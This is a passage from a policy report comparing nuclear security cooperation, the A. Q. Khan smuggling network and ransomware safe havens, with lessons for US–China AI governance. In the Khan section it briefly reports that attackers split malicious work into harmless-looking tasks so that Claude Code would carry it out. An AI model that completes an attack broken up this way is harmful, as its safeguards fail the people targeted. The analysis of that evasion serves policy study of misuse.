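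The summits left out the security of military material, which makes up most of the world's weapons-usable stock. Countries' pledges were voluntary and often hedged, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. Holgate points out that no binding international rules or inspections check how well a country guards its material, because governments regard nuclear security as their own business. A leader could win praise for sending away uranium that a research reactor no longer needed while facing no penalty for leaving a military store poorly guarded.

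Voluntary pledges helped produce some binding law. Many countries promised to ratify a 2005 amendment that strengthened the main treaty on protecting nuclear material. Ratifications rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016, when the amendment took effect.

### Russia withdraws

In autumn 2012 Russia refused to renew the Nunn–Lugar agreement. The Kremlin complained that the programme was "very aggressive and intrusive" and said that it no longer needed the money, according to The Moscow Times. Russia also objected that the agreement protected the United States and its contractors from nearly all liability for accidents, and that it gave Americans access to sensitive Russian sites without giving Russians the same access in the United States.

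A narrower arrangement replaced the Nunn-Lugar agreement in June 2013. The White House's *United States and the Russian Federation Sign New Bilateral Framework* (2013) presented it as reinforcing a longstanding partnership. But Horner and Collina's *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* reports that Russia took over the destruction of its missiles and chemical weapons, and that its defence ministry no longer took part. Work with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, could continue, and Russia could now bring legal claims over accidents.

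After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the US Energy Department reviewed its work in Russia but did not suspend it. In December, Congress withheld the $92.3 million the department had requested for nuclear security there, and Russian officials told the Americans in Moscow that most of the joint work was over. The United States could no longer fund work at Russia's weapons plants, at facilities that processed nuclear material in bulk, or at most other sites with large amounts of bomb material. It had planned to improve security at eight Rosatom sites, and an Energy Department spokesman said Russia would pay for the work instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *White House Reviewing Nuclear Budget* (2015). A few projects survived, including the return of Soviet-supplied uranium from other countries.

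Russia had already turned against the summits in autumn 2014, when it skipped a planning meeting for the 2016 one. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting* reports that Russia objected to how much control earlier hosts had over the preparations, and to small groups of countries drafting plans for international bodies such as the IAEA. The Hudson Institute notes that Moscow had more influence inside the IAEA than at the summits. Russia was the only one of the 53 countries in the summit process that did not attend in 2016. That October it suspended an agreement with the United States on nuclear research and ended another on converting Russian reactors to safer fuel, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016).

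The Global Initiative lasted longer. Its members confirmed the United States and Russia as co-chairs in 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea, and held a full meeting in Buenos Aires in 2019. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *President Putin Affirms Importance of GICNT* (2019) records that Putin sent a message of support. In 2022, the Global Initiative paused all official meetings until further notice. Its announcement gave no reason, but the obvious one is Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that year.

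### Shared interest or Russian weakness?

A shared fear of nuclear terrorism arguably kept the United States and Russia working together through serious quarrels. After Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, many joint security programmes stopped, but nonproliferation work continued largely as before. Even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the two governments worked together on Iran's nuclear programme and on removing Syria's chemical weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *Russian-U.S. Cooperative Threat Reduction Beyond Nunn-Lugar and Ukraine* describes. The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism also kept meeting for years.

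A less flattering explanation is that Russia accepted American help because it was poor, and stopped when it could afford to. Bunn told PRI (2015) that, with relations so bad over Ukraine, it was no longer politically sustainable in Russia to admit to being weak and needing American help. The timing supports the less flattering explanation, since Russia refused to renew Nunn–Lugar more than a year before it annexed Crimea. At Degelen, Russia left the United States paying the bills even after oil revenue had made the Russian government rich.

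Russian weakness explains the work inside Russia better than shared interest does. That work was intrusive, the United States paid for it, and Russians increasingly found it humiliating. Shared interest explains more of what the two countries did elsewhere. But the Global Initiative required little of Russia and gave it equal standing with the United States, so the initiative's survival is weak evidence that either side would have made sacrifices for it.

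Neither explanation fully accounts for the uranium purchase. Russia needed the money when it signed, but it kept delivering after its economy had recovered and relations had worsened. The deal ended after 20 years because Russia had delivered all the uranium. Russian leaders seem to have found a sale easier to defend than an aid programme.

After cooperation ended, Russia still had strong reason to keep the bomb material on its territory from terrorists, and it promised to pay for the guards and equipment itself. Washington lost much of its ability to check whether Russia was doing so. But the United States had good reason to guard its own material whatever Russia did, so the loss of trust did less damage than it would between two suppliers of AI models.

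China is far richer than Russia was in the 1990s, so Washington is unlikely to get access to Chinese AI laboratories by paying for it. A trade that both sides can defend at home and joint work in third countries are more plausible. The spectrometer agreement at Degelen also suggests a way to check compliance. American experts could test on a Chinese company's own computers whether a model refuses an agreed set of dangerous requests, and leave with only a pass or fail result, while Chinese experts did the same in the United States. But the tests could reveal which attacks each government fears most. The results could also quickly become outdated, because a company can retrain its model the day after the inspectors leave, whereas plutonium sealed under concrete stays in place.

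## The A. Q. Khan network and the failure of supplier controls

Physical security can protect bomb material from theft, but it can't stop a country from buying the equipment to make its own. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, sold such equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2003, after years of buying it for Pakistan. Throughout this time, the main supplier countries had common export rules that Washington and Moscow had helped write. Khan's network got around these rules by having the roughly one million parts of a centrifuge plant made separately, in countries where few officials would ask what the parts were for.

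### From Almelo to Kahuta

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it in gas form so fast that the heavier isotope moves outwards. Each machine enriches the uranium only slightly, so a plant needs thousands. In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands on centrifuges for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium that makes fuel for power stations. He left in 1975 with "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints", according to a 1979 Washington Post report that Mian (2007) quotes in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*. The lists were nearly as useful as blueprints, because Pakistan could use them to find companies able to make the parts.

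The Dutch government already suspected Khan. Ruud Lubbers, economy minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that it could follow him (Dawn, *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*). Khan then went on holiday to Pakistan and never came back. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because of procedural mistakes. Lubbers, by then prime minister, says the authorities could have tried again but did not, at the CIA's request. He was speaking decades later and had some reason to share the blame. The Dutch were also slow to warn their partners. In January 1980 a British MP asked Margaret Thatcher why they had waited four years to tell Britain about the breach (Hansard, 1980).

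In Pakistan, Khan took charge of a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) describes how the buyers adapted as suppliers tightened controls. When suppliers restricted complete units in the late 1970s, Pakistan bought components instead. It also bought unfinished parts, which the controls did not always cover, and machines to make parts itself. Agents paid up to 50% above the market price and hid sensitive items in long lists of useless ones. Other dealers kept their shipments small. Alfred Hempel, a German who supplied India, often sent heavy water, which some reactors use, in lots just under 1,000 kg, the amount at which sellers had to give notice.

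Pakistan often sent two or three agents after the same product. If officials blocked half of all attempts, and each decision was independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded would still be seven in eight. Some of the buying was also legal. Peter Griffin, a British engineer who supplied Khan for 25 years, boasts that his shipments complied with the controls in force at the time.

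### American tolerance during the Afghan war

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States armed the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. It also promised Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years, partly hoping that a more secure Pakistan would not build a nuclear bomb, according to Asia News Network's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option*.

American officials knew a good deal about what Pakistan was buying. According to the National Security Archive, President Reagan told Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, in December 1982 not to assemble or test a nuclear device or pass on the technology for one. In August 1984 officials described a "stark choice" between accepting Pakistan's nuclear work and ending the security relationship, which would have endangered the Afghan resistance. The head of the US arms control agency wanted Reagan to threaten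 to cut off aid if Pakistan enriched uranium above 5%, the level for reactor fuel. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) shows that Reagan's letter to Zia set the limit but left out the explicit threat. Zia replied that Pakistan had no intention of making a bomb, and did not mention the limit.

American courts were dealing with the same purchases. In July 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested a Pakistani, Nazir Ahmed Vaid, who was trying to smuggle out krytrons, switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. State Department lawyers wanted a vigorous prosecution, but a plea bargain let Vaid off with deportation. A senior arms control official later conceded that the department might have held back for fear of upsetting relations with Pakistan. Dawn reports that after a later smuggling conviction, Reagan invoked a law that cut off aid to Pakistan, then immediately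 waived the cutoff. Washington stopped the aid only in 1990, soon after Soviet troops left Afghanistan.

The United States pressed Turkey and other countries to block sales to Pakistan's bomb programme even while it was giving Pakistan aid, but it put the contest with Moscow first. Cutting off aid might not have stopped the programme. The officials who described the "stark choice" feared that Pakistan would then have nothing to lose, and Pakistan did carry on after the 1990 cutoff, testing a bomb in 1998. American tolerance probably mattered more for the spread of the technology beyond Pakistan, because Khan's suppliers stayed in business and he could use them to supply other countries.

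### The customers

Khan's first major customer was Iran, which received help with centrifuges in 1987. In the mid-1990s Iran bought two containers of used machines for about $3 million in cash, which an Iranian delivered to Dubai in two briefcases. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, put these early exports at 500 machines, which could make only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year. But the machines and know-how saved Iran a great deal of work, and Albright and Hinderstein doubt that it could have learned to enrich uranium without the network.

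In 1990 Khan offered Iraq help with centrifuges and a bomb design. The Iraqis suspected an American trap and asked for a sample. They later told inspectors that nothing had come of the offer. North Korea probably received designs, a few sample centrifuges and lists of suppliers, though it has denied having a centrifuge programme and Pakistan has disclosed little.

Libya turned Khan down in January 1984 because it thought the project too demanding. It returned in the 1990s and eventually ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, enough to enrich uranium for about ten bombs a year. Each centrifuge had roughly a hundred different components. The network also gave Libya a bomb design, apparently one that China had given Pakistan, with handwritten notes from lectures by Chinese weapons experts.

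### How the network filled the Libyan order

Khan's drawings and manufacturing manuals let ordinary engineering companies make centrifuge parts without knowing what the parts were. The best-documented example is SCOPE, a Malaysian factory with about 30 permanent staff. Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, placed an order with it in 2001 for what he said were oil and gas components. According to a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), a Swiss engineer named Urs Tinner set up the machines, took back each drawing when a part was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets.

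The SCOPE factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore, in grades that export controls did not cover, and made 14 types of component. Malaysian nuclear experts who later saw photographs of the parts could not confirm that they were for a centrifuge. SCOPE made only about 15% of the components meant for Libya. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African company built the equipment for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges and removing it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) names 13 countries from which the network obtained or shipped goods.

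SCOPE sent its parts to a trading company in Dubai, and its records show no exports to Libya. The network repackaged goods in Dubai's free zone, where officials checked little, and sent them on. When a supplier wanted to know who the final user was, the network named a false one. For example, two members in South Africa altered an innocent company's old order forms to get German flow meters for Pakistan's enrichment plants.

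The network had more trouble with the rotor, the spinning part, which has to be exceptionally strong and precise. The South African company tried to make steel rotors and failed. Libya had received two of the advanced centrifuges in 2000, but the components that arrived for its large order included no rotating parts, so it could not complete any more machines from them. Even so, Albright and Hinderstein think Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network.

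### Why the controls failed

Export lists mainly covered finished equipment and a few specialized parts, and Khan's buyers knew how to choose items that fell just outside them. Governments also enforced the rules separately. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group told one another when they refused a sale but not when they approved one, so nobody could see that a series of harmless-looking purchases added up to a centrifuge plant.

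Turkey's and South Africa's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group even helped the network, because companies there could buy from other members with hardly any checks on what they did with the goods. Malaysia was outside the group and had weak export laws. In some of the countries that the network used, people in the network broke no law.

Intelligence agencies had partly penetrated the network by 2000 and kept watching it to learn more. They had good reason to wait, since arresting one dealer would have warned the others and left most of the network in place. But while they waited, Khan supplied Libya with about two tonnes of uranium gas in 2000 and 2001, and with the bomb design in late 2001 or early 2002.

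### Exposure and punishment

In June 2003 Urs Tinner's family signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company. On 4 October officials searched the German-owned ship BBC China in the Italian port of Taranto and seized five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. They missed other parts from Turkey, which went on to Libya on the same ship. On 19 December Libya announced that it had been secretly developing a nuclear capability, and it then let inspectors in. Libya had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States before the seizure, so the seizure may have hastened its decision rather than caused it.

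Pakistan still hesitated to arrest Khan, a national hero. Early in 2004 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told President Pervez Musharraf that Washington was about to publish what it knew. Khan confessed that February to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Musharraf pardoned Khan, who then spent several years under house arrest. Pakistan let the IAEA send him written questions but allowed no foreigner to interview him.

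Khan's associates also received light punishment. Albright and Rietz report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, served two years, while two men in South Africa mostly served house arrest. Malaysia held Tahir for four years without charging him. Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail* reports that Urs Tinner and his brother Marco were sentenced to 50 and 41 months, which they had already served while awaiting trial, and that their father received a suspended sentence. The judges presented evidence that the family had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, mostly from Tahir.

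The Swiss case was hard to try because the Swiss government, under American pressure, had secretly ordered most of the evidence destroyed, about 900,000 files. Washington wanted to protect the CIA's work with the Tinners. Albright and Rietz think the convictions will deter others. This seems optimistic, since by their own count the network had more than 50 key people and most of them never faced a court.

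### What did Pakistan's government know?

In 2004 Khan said he had acted alone, but he later claimed he had only followed government orders. Albright and Rietz doubt the later claim. They think he sold to Iran and Libya without government authority and went beyond what the government had approved for North Korea. Fitzpatrick thinks state involvement varied, from the purchases for Pakistan's own programme, which the state authorized and paid for, to the Libyan sales, which were almost entirely private business.

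Someone in Pakistan's government very likely knew something. Centrifuges from the national programme left the country, and Tahir told the police that some were flown directly from Pakistan to Libya. For almost two decades, Pakistani governments denied that Khan was exporting and obstructed investigations. This suggests negligence at best and probably some complicity, but it doesn't show that Pakistan's leaders ordered the sales. A government that wants to help another country in secret can present the help as private crime, and outsiders may never prove otherwise.

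### The repairs

In May 2003 President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which countries agree to help stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and the goods used to make them. Russia joined in 2004. China has stayed out, questioning whether the searches are legal, so the initiative gives its members no agreed way to stop cargo that crosses Chinese territory. Albright and Hinderstein credit it with the BBC China seizure, but searchers missed the Turkish parts, which shows how much a search depends on knowing which crates to open.

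China voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540 in April 2004. The resolution requires every country to criminalize helping non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to have effective export controls. It makes governments responsible for what leaves their territory, so other countries can demand that a government act without first proving that it ordered a sale. On paper, this is joint denial, with the great powers imposing a rule on everyone. Some developing countries resented having no part in negotiating it.

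Compliance has fallen far short of what the resolution requires. In his testimony to the US Congress, *Nuclear Black Markets*, Fitzpatrick (2007) credited the United States and Russia with leading the effort to create the rule, but said neither had made carrying it out a high priority. He called the follow-through "feeble, to the point of negligence". The resolution did not set a common list of controlled goods or provide for inspectors. Nearly all UN members have since reported on their laws to a Security Council committee, but a country can pass such laws without inspecting any shipping containers.

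The Nuclear Suppliers Group responded more directly to Khan's methods in May 2004, when its members agreed to adopt "catch-all" rules. These let officials block the export of an unlisted item if they suspect that the buyer wants it for a nuclear weapon. Such a rule would have applied to SCOPE's aluminium only if officials had suspected how it would be used.

### What a network would need now

Khan's network needed stolen designs, willing manufacturers, a place to relabel goods and several years. A group that wanted dangerous AI capabilities could train a model or obtain a copy of one. The AI entries below are rough estimates.

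| | Centrifuge plant for Libya | Training a powerful model | Using a copied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Stolen drawings and manuals | Published research and some trade secrets | Contained in the file |
| Equipment | About a million parts | Thousands of advanced chips, bought or rented | One or a few servers, bought or rented |
| People | Engineers and machinists in many countries | A team of skilled researchers | A few competent engineers |
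| Transport | Ships and aircraft, often through Dubai | Freight, or none if the chips are rented | An internet connection |
| Time | Several years | Months | Hours or days |

Training a model is the closer match to Khan's business, because smugglers can move the chips it requires through front companies and third countries. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) judges that smugglers are probably taking large numbers of chips into China. A buyer could also rent modest amounts of computing power from several companies, so that no single company saw the whole project.

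A copied model removes most of these obstacles. The IAEA was disturbed to find that Khan's network kept much of its sensitive information, including material on bomb design, in electronic form. Investigators could not be sure that they had found every copy. But Libya could not have built a bomb from the files alone, because it lacked the uranium and the skill to make the parts. A model's weights, by contrast, are useful as soon as someone runs them. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that nobody can verify the end use of a model on private hardware. An attacker would therefore not need to invent a false end user.

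Export officials' experience is more useful where a supplier still deals with each customer. The hackers who divided their attack into harmless-looking tasks for Claude Code used much the same trick as Khan's buyers. A terrorist could try it too, by dividing an order among companies that make synthetic DNA. Suppliers can counter the trick by comparing what they see. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's "no-undercut" rule, a member that refuses a sale on non-proliferation grounds tells the other members, who must not sell the same item to that buyer. American and Chinese AI companies could exchange similar notices about customers they have banned for trying to build weapons, which would make safety arbitrage harder. But customers can change their names, and the notices might reveal how each company detects misuse. Either government could also misuse the system to pursue people it merely disliked.

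Intelligence agencies watched Khan's network and waited to act, but they would have less reason to do so with the theft of an AI model's weights. They could let Khan's centrifuge parts travel as far as Italy and still take them off the ship. If they let a thief leave with the weights so they could find the buyers, they would have no way to get every copy back.

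## Ransomware and the states that shelter criminal hackers

Governments can shelter criminal hackers simply by declining to arrest them, so they often don't need to lie. Pakistan, by contrast, denied for years that A. Q. Khan was exporting anything. In 2021 the United States asked Russia to act against ransomware gangs on its territory. Russia arrested 14 suspects seven months after the two presidents met, but it invaded Ukraine six weeks later and the cooperation ended.

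### Why a gang needs a safe haven

Most ransomware gangs copy a victim's files before locking them. They demand cryptocurrency for the key and can also threaten to publish the files on a "leak site". In most large gangs, developers write the malware and run the leak site, while partners called affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. Other criminals sell the gangs stolen passwords, rent them servers and launder their money.

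Ransomware attacks can cross any border, but the attackers live under some government's jurisdiction, and investigators often learn their names. *Evil Corp* (2024), a paper from Britain's National Crime Agency, describes a Moscow gang by that name that extorted at least $300 million. Its members worked out of cafés in the city and went on holiday together. The United States offers $5 million for information leading to the arrest of the gang's founder, Maksim Yakubets, but Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens.

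Hackers who leave a safe haven, or never had one, can face arrest and long prison sentences. Polish border police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian member of the REvil gang, in 2021. An American court later sentenced him to almost 14 years in prison, as Jones (2025) reported for The Register.

### Tolerance, protection and orders

A government can tolerate a gang without having any contact with it. The gang avoids local victims, and the police leave it alone. Some ransomware checks a computer's language settings and shuts down if it finds Russian. Ransomware operators now also forbid attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China and India, according to *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a report by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future.

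Some gangs get active protection and provide services in return. The best evidence comes from Conti, a gang that declared its support for Russia when the invasion of Ukraine began. Within days, someone leaked tens of thousands of its internal messages. In them, a senior member called "Professor" mentioned contacts in Russia's foreign intelligence service who wanted information about COVID-19. Recorded Future thinks he was either an informant or paying bribes to avoid arrest. Conti also broke into Academi, an American military contractor, and the Russian government apparently received some of the files, though it is unclear whether anyone ordered the attack. Criminals have reason to exaggerate their government connections when talking to each other, so the chats are better evidence of contact than of who was in charge.

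Yakubets's father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, was a former high-ranking officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. After the United States charged Yakubets in December 2019, Benderskiy gave Evil Corp's senior members security and made sure the Russian authorities did not pursue them. The National Crime Agency also says that Russian intelligence had earlier ordered the gang to attack and spy on NATO allies. It gives no details of these operations, so outsiders can't check the claim.

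The evidence that state officers gave hackers orders is firmer in the Yahoo case. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two FSB officers with directing criminals who broke into 500 million Yahoo accounts. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, was already wanted in the United States. Prosecutors said the FSB officers used him instead of arresting him, and that he searched the accounts for gift card numbers to enrich himself. Another, Karim Baratov, lived in Canada and pleaded guilty after his arrest there.

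China relies more on contractors. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight employees of the Chinese company i-Soon and two police officers. They said that i-Soon billed Chinese agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that it sometimes hacked first and found a buyer later. A 2020 case looks more like the Russian pattern. The accused hackers had attacked video game companies for profit, and one of them believed that his ties to China's Ministry of State Security protected him from the police. No court has tested these allegations, although internal i-Soon files leaked in 2024 also describe hacking for the government.

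The North Korean government commits cybercrime itself. In 2021, American prosecutors charged three of its military intelligence officers with conspiring to steal or extort more than $1.3 billion, and the FBI blames North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Other governments cannot persuade North Korea to arrest its officers for work it assigned them. But prosecutors said the three had at times worked from China and Russia, and those governments could expel North Korean hackers.

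### From Colonial Pipeline to the REvil arrests

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, found that a gang called DarkSide had encrypted some of its business computers. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and worried drivers emptied filling stations. Colonial paid the gang about $4.4 million, and the FBI later recovered roughly half of it. President Biden said he had no evidence of Russian government involvement, but that Russia had some responsibility because the attackers were there.

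Biden met President Putin in Geneva on 16 June and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that hackers should leave alone. The two agreed that experts from both governments would discuss such limits and follow up on specific cases. Just over two weeks later, REvil attacked the software company Kaseya and used its servers to spread ransomware to its customers' networks. Biden called Putin and urged him to act.

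The expert group met in private, and the Americans passed on information about suspects. This made few demands on either side, since Russia did not have to open its agencies to inspection and the United States could see for itself whether arrests followed. But in September, the FBI's deputy director said he had seen no sign of a Russian crackdown. In October, US Cyber Command and a foreign partner disrupted REvil's servers themselves, and the gang stopped operating.

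On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had raided 25 addresses and detained 14 suspected REvil members at the request of the United States. An American official said that one of them was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. By then Russian troops were massing near Ukraine, and talks with the West about Russia's security demands had just failed. Moscow may have made the arrests partly to remind Washington that it could lose Russian help against hackers. Moscow gave up little by making them, because REvil had already stopped operating.

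Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. In April a Russian security official said that Washington had withdrawn from the talks and closed the channel.

Only eight of the 14 detainees faced charges in court, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). The charges concerned stolen payment cards, not the ransomware attacks. In October 2024 a court sentenced four of the men to up to six and a half years. In June 2025 another four received five years but were released immediately because of the time they had already spent in custody. The court also confiscated two BMWs, a Mercedes and more than $1 million in cash.

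American withdrawal may have weakened the prosecution, since much of the evidence about the victims was in the United States. But Russia had its own access to the suspects and their computers. The case suggests that a foreign government can verify that suspects were arrested far more easily than it can verify that they were prosecuted honestly.

### Payments and attacks

Ransomware payments did not fall noticeably while the two governments were talking. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that victims paid about $1 billion in 2021. Payments dropped by more than a third in 2022, then reached a record of over $1.1 billion in 2023. The war is a likelier cause of the 2022 drop than the arrests that preceded it. The war divided gangs that had both Russian and Ukrainian members, and new sanctions made many victims afraid to pay Russian criminals.

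Payments have since fallen to $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025, although Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to pass $900 million as it identifies more payments, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Attacks, however, have increased. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* counted 977 new victims on leak sites in the first quarter of 2024 and 2,122 in the same quarter of 2026.

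The share of ransomware victims who pay fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 63.8% in 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and then to 28% in 2025. The last drop is suspiciously steep. Gangs list false victims on their leak sites, and one calling itself Babuk 2.0 copied about 90% of its list from other gangs' sites. If such claims inflate the number of attacks, the true share who pay is higher than 28%. Even so, better backups and police action have probably reduced gangs' income more than the 2021 talks did.

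Western governments have mostly continued to act against ransomware gangs without Russia. In May 2024, European police and their partners began Operation Endgame, a campaign against the malware, servers and money launderers that the gangs depend on. That September, Western authorities seized the infrastructure of two Russian money-laundering services, Cryptex and UAPS. About a week later, Russian investigators said they had arrested nearly 100 people connected with the services. Recorded Future had seen no comparable action against Conti's senior members, and concludes that Moscow acts against criminals who bring it only trouble and protects those who supply intelligence. Bribery and rivalry between Russian agencies could also explain part of this pattern.

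The European Union and Britain also imposed further sanctions in July 2026, on ransomware developers and on companies accused of renting servers to gangs (Koroleva 2026, *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*). Sanctions can hurt a gang even when the state sheltering it does nothing. Those imposed on Evil Corp in 2019 forced it to abandon its main malware and disguise its work, and its influence dwindled. But it still collected a $40 million ransom afterwards, the largest on record at the time.

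It makes a large difference when the state where hackers operate is willing to cooperate with investigators. In November 2026 Ukrainian police, working with the FBI, searched 66 places and arrested four suspected leaders of a network that included former Conti members. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine exposes ransomware network extorting US oil, healthcare firms*, reports that the suspects face up to 15 years in prison.

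### The two cybercrime conventions

Two treaties are meant to make such cooperation routine. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of European states, opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001. Russia later proposed a rival treaty, which became the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime and opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The membership figures below come from Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* and Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026).

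| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force, with 82 members | 96 signatories, but only 3 of the 40 ratifications it needs |
| United States | Member | Has not signed |
| Russia | Never signed | Signed, with ratification planned |
| China | Never signed | Signed |
| Who can join | States that existing members agree to invite | Any state |
| Sharing of electronic evidence | For any crime | For crimes in the treaty and others punishable by at least four years in prison |

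The obligations are otherwise similar. Members must criminalize hacking and computer fraud, authorize their police to preserve data and intercept traffic, and assist one another's investigations. A member that refuses to extradite one of its own citizens must, if asked, refer the case to its own prosecutors.

Russia objected to an article of the Budapest Convention as a violation of sovereignty. The article lets police obtain data stored in another member state without asking that state's government, if someone with legal authority over the data consents. A former senior official of the Budapest committee says Russia misread the article. Russia probably had other motives too, because its own proposals for the UN treaty covered "extremism" and other political offences, which other governments kept out of the final text.

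Human rights groups still object to the UN convention because it largely leaves each government to decide how to protect rights, and some governments may treat peaceful criticism as a serious crime. A government that punishes insults to its leader with four years in prison could ask a second government for a critic's messages. The second could refuse if it thought the request was political persecution, so the danger is greatest when both governments are repressive. The text of the Budapest Convention allows evidence sharing for even more crimes, but its members can choose which countries to admit.

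A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement that would extend the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that Russia has proposed adding extremism, offences concerning historical content and the criminal use of AI. China wants to criminalize deliberately spreading false information with AI. The European Union and Britain want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone adds new crimes. A gap involving AI would be hard to find, since the convention already covers hacking, whatever tools the hacker uses.

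Neither treaty does much to stop a government from sheltering its hackers. Such a government can refuse a request that it thinks would harm its essential interests, or try suspects on minor charges, and no inspectors check its compliance. Both treaties work best between governments that already want to help each other.

The same is true of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, which the United States launched in October 2021 without inviting Russia. It has grown to 76 countries and organizations, but its October 2026 summit ended without a joint statement (Pundyk, Kim and Pérez-Alonso, 2026, *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?*).

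### What the host stands to lose

Ransomware is a poor fit for joint denial because most of the harm falls on rivals of the state that shelters the hackers. Russia accounted for only 0.3% of the 7,576 victims claimed on leak sites in one year and ranked 43rd among target countries, according to IntelFusions' *Extortion crew hits Russian firms and flags who paid* (2026). The United States is the most frequent target.

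The host is therefore in the same position as power B in the second game of the first section. With the figures assumed there, joint restriction would benefit the host only if its expected harm were above about 33, rather than 20. A host that also gets intelligence from its criminals would have to give that up. If the intelligence were worth another 20, the threshold would rise to about 56.

Imprisoned hackers are useful in diplomacy too. In August 2024 the United States returned two convicted Russian hackers, Roman Seleznev and Vladislav Klyushin, in a large prisoner exchange. A government that bargains for the release of imprisoned hackers shows other hackers that it may one day do the same for them.

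### Would cheaper AI-driven attacks expose the host?

A gang in Moscow spares Russian companies because Russian police can arrest its members, and because the Russian-speaking forums where it recruits enforce a ban on attacking them. Someone in another country who runs attacks with an AI model doesn't depend on those forums or on the Russian government's tolerance. As attacks become cheaper, more of them should come from people the host state can't control, and its own companies would be targets like any others.

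There are early signs that Russia is exposed to ransomware, though little evidence connects them with AI. *New pro-Ukraine hacker group targets Russian companies with custom ransomware* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a gang called VantaCore has attacked at least seven Russian organizations and demanded millions of dollars. The leak-site figures may also understate Russian losses, since attackers with political aims don't always publicize their victims.

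Exposure to ransomware does not necessarily give rivals a common interest. Russia would like VantaCore's members arrested, but Ukraine and its supporters have little reason to help. Careless attacks have hurt Russia before. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, which the United States blames on North Korea, infected computers at Russia's interior ministry. A few weeks later NotPetya, malware that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to the Russian oil company Rosneft. Russia kept sheltering hackers after both attacks. A state that shelters hackers can also respond to new threats by improving its own defences and leaving its rivals to do the same.

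AI might also change the host's calculation by making the criminals less useful. A state with a model that can take over a company network for a few hundred dollars needs a gang's skills less. It might still want the gang for deniability, but using the gang this way could become riskier. Kempkey and colleagues argue that in proxy wars, autonomous systems and faster decisions weaken the deniability and slack that once let patrons restrain their proxies. If hackers' AI agents worked as fast, a host might learn of an attack on a rival's fuel supply only after the damage was done, and face retaliation for an attack it never wanted.

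China has more to lose from ransomware than Russia, because its companies are more deeply involved in the world economy. In November 2023 the LockBit gang attacked the New York arm of China's largest bank, ICBC, and disrupted trading in American government bonds. China would be unlikely to hand over contractors who spy for it, and the 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi on cyber theft did not require it to. Cooperation could more realistically start with criminals who provide China with no intelligence. Chinese and American AI companies could close these criminals' accounts without waiting for either government to make arrests, although this would not affect gangs that run open-weight models on their own computers.

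## US–China cooperation on terrorism, nonproliferation and biosecurity

Since 2001 the United States and China have announced joint work against terrorists, nuclear smugglers, hackers and epidemics, and have usually done less than they announced. They did best at narrow technical jobs, such as removing bomb-grade uranium from Chinese-built reactors in Ghana and Nigeria, and worst on terrorism, because they never agreed on who counted as a terrorist. China has also twice suspended talks on shared threats to protest American support for Taiwan.

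### Counterterrorism after September 2001

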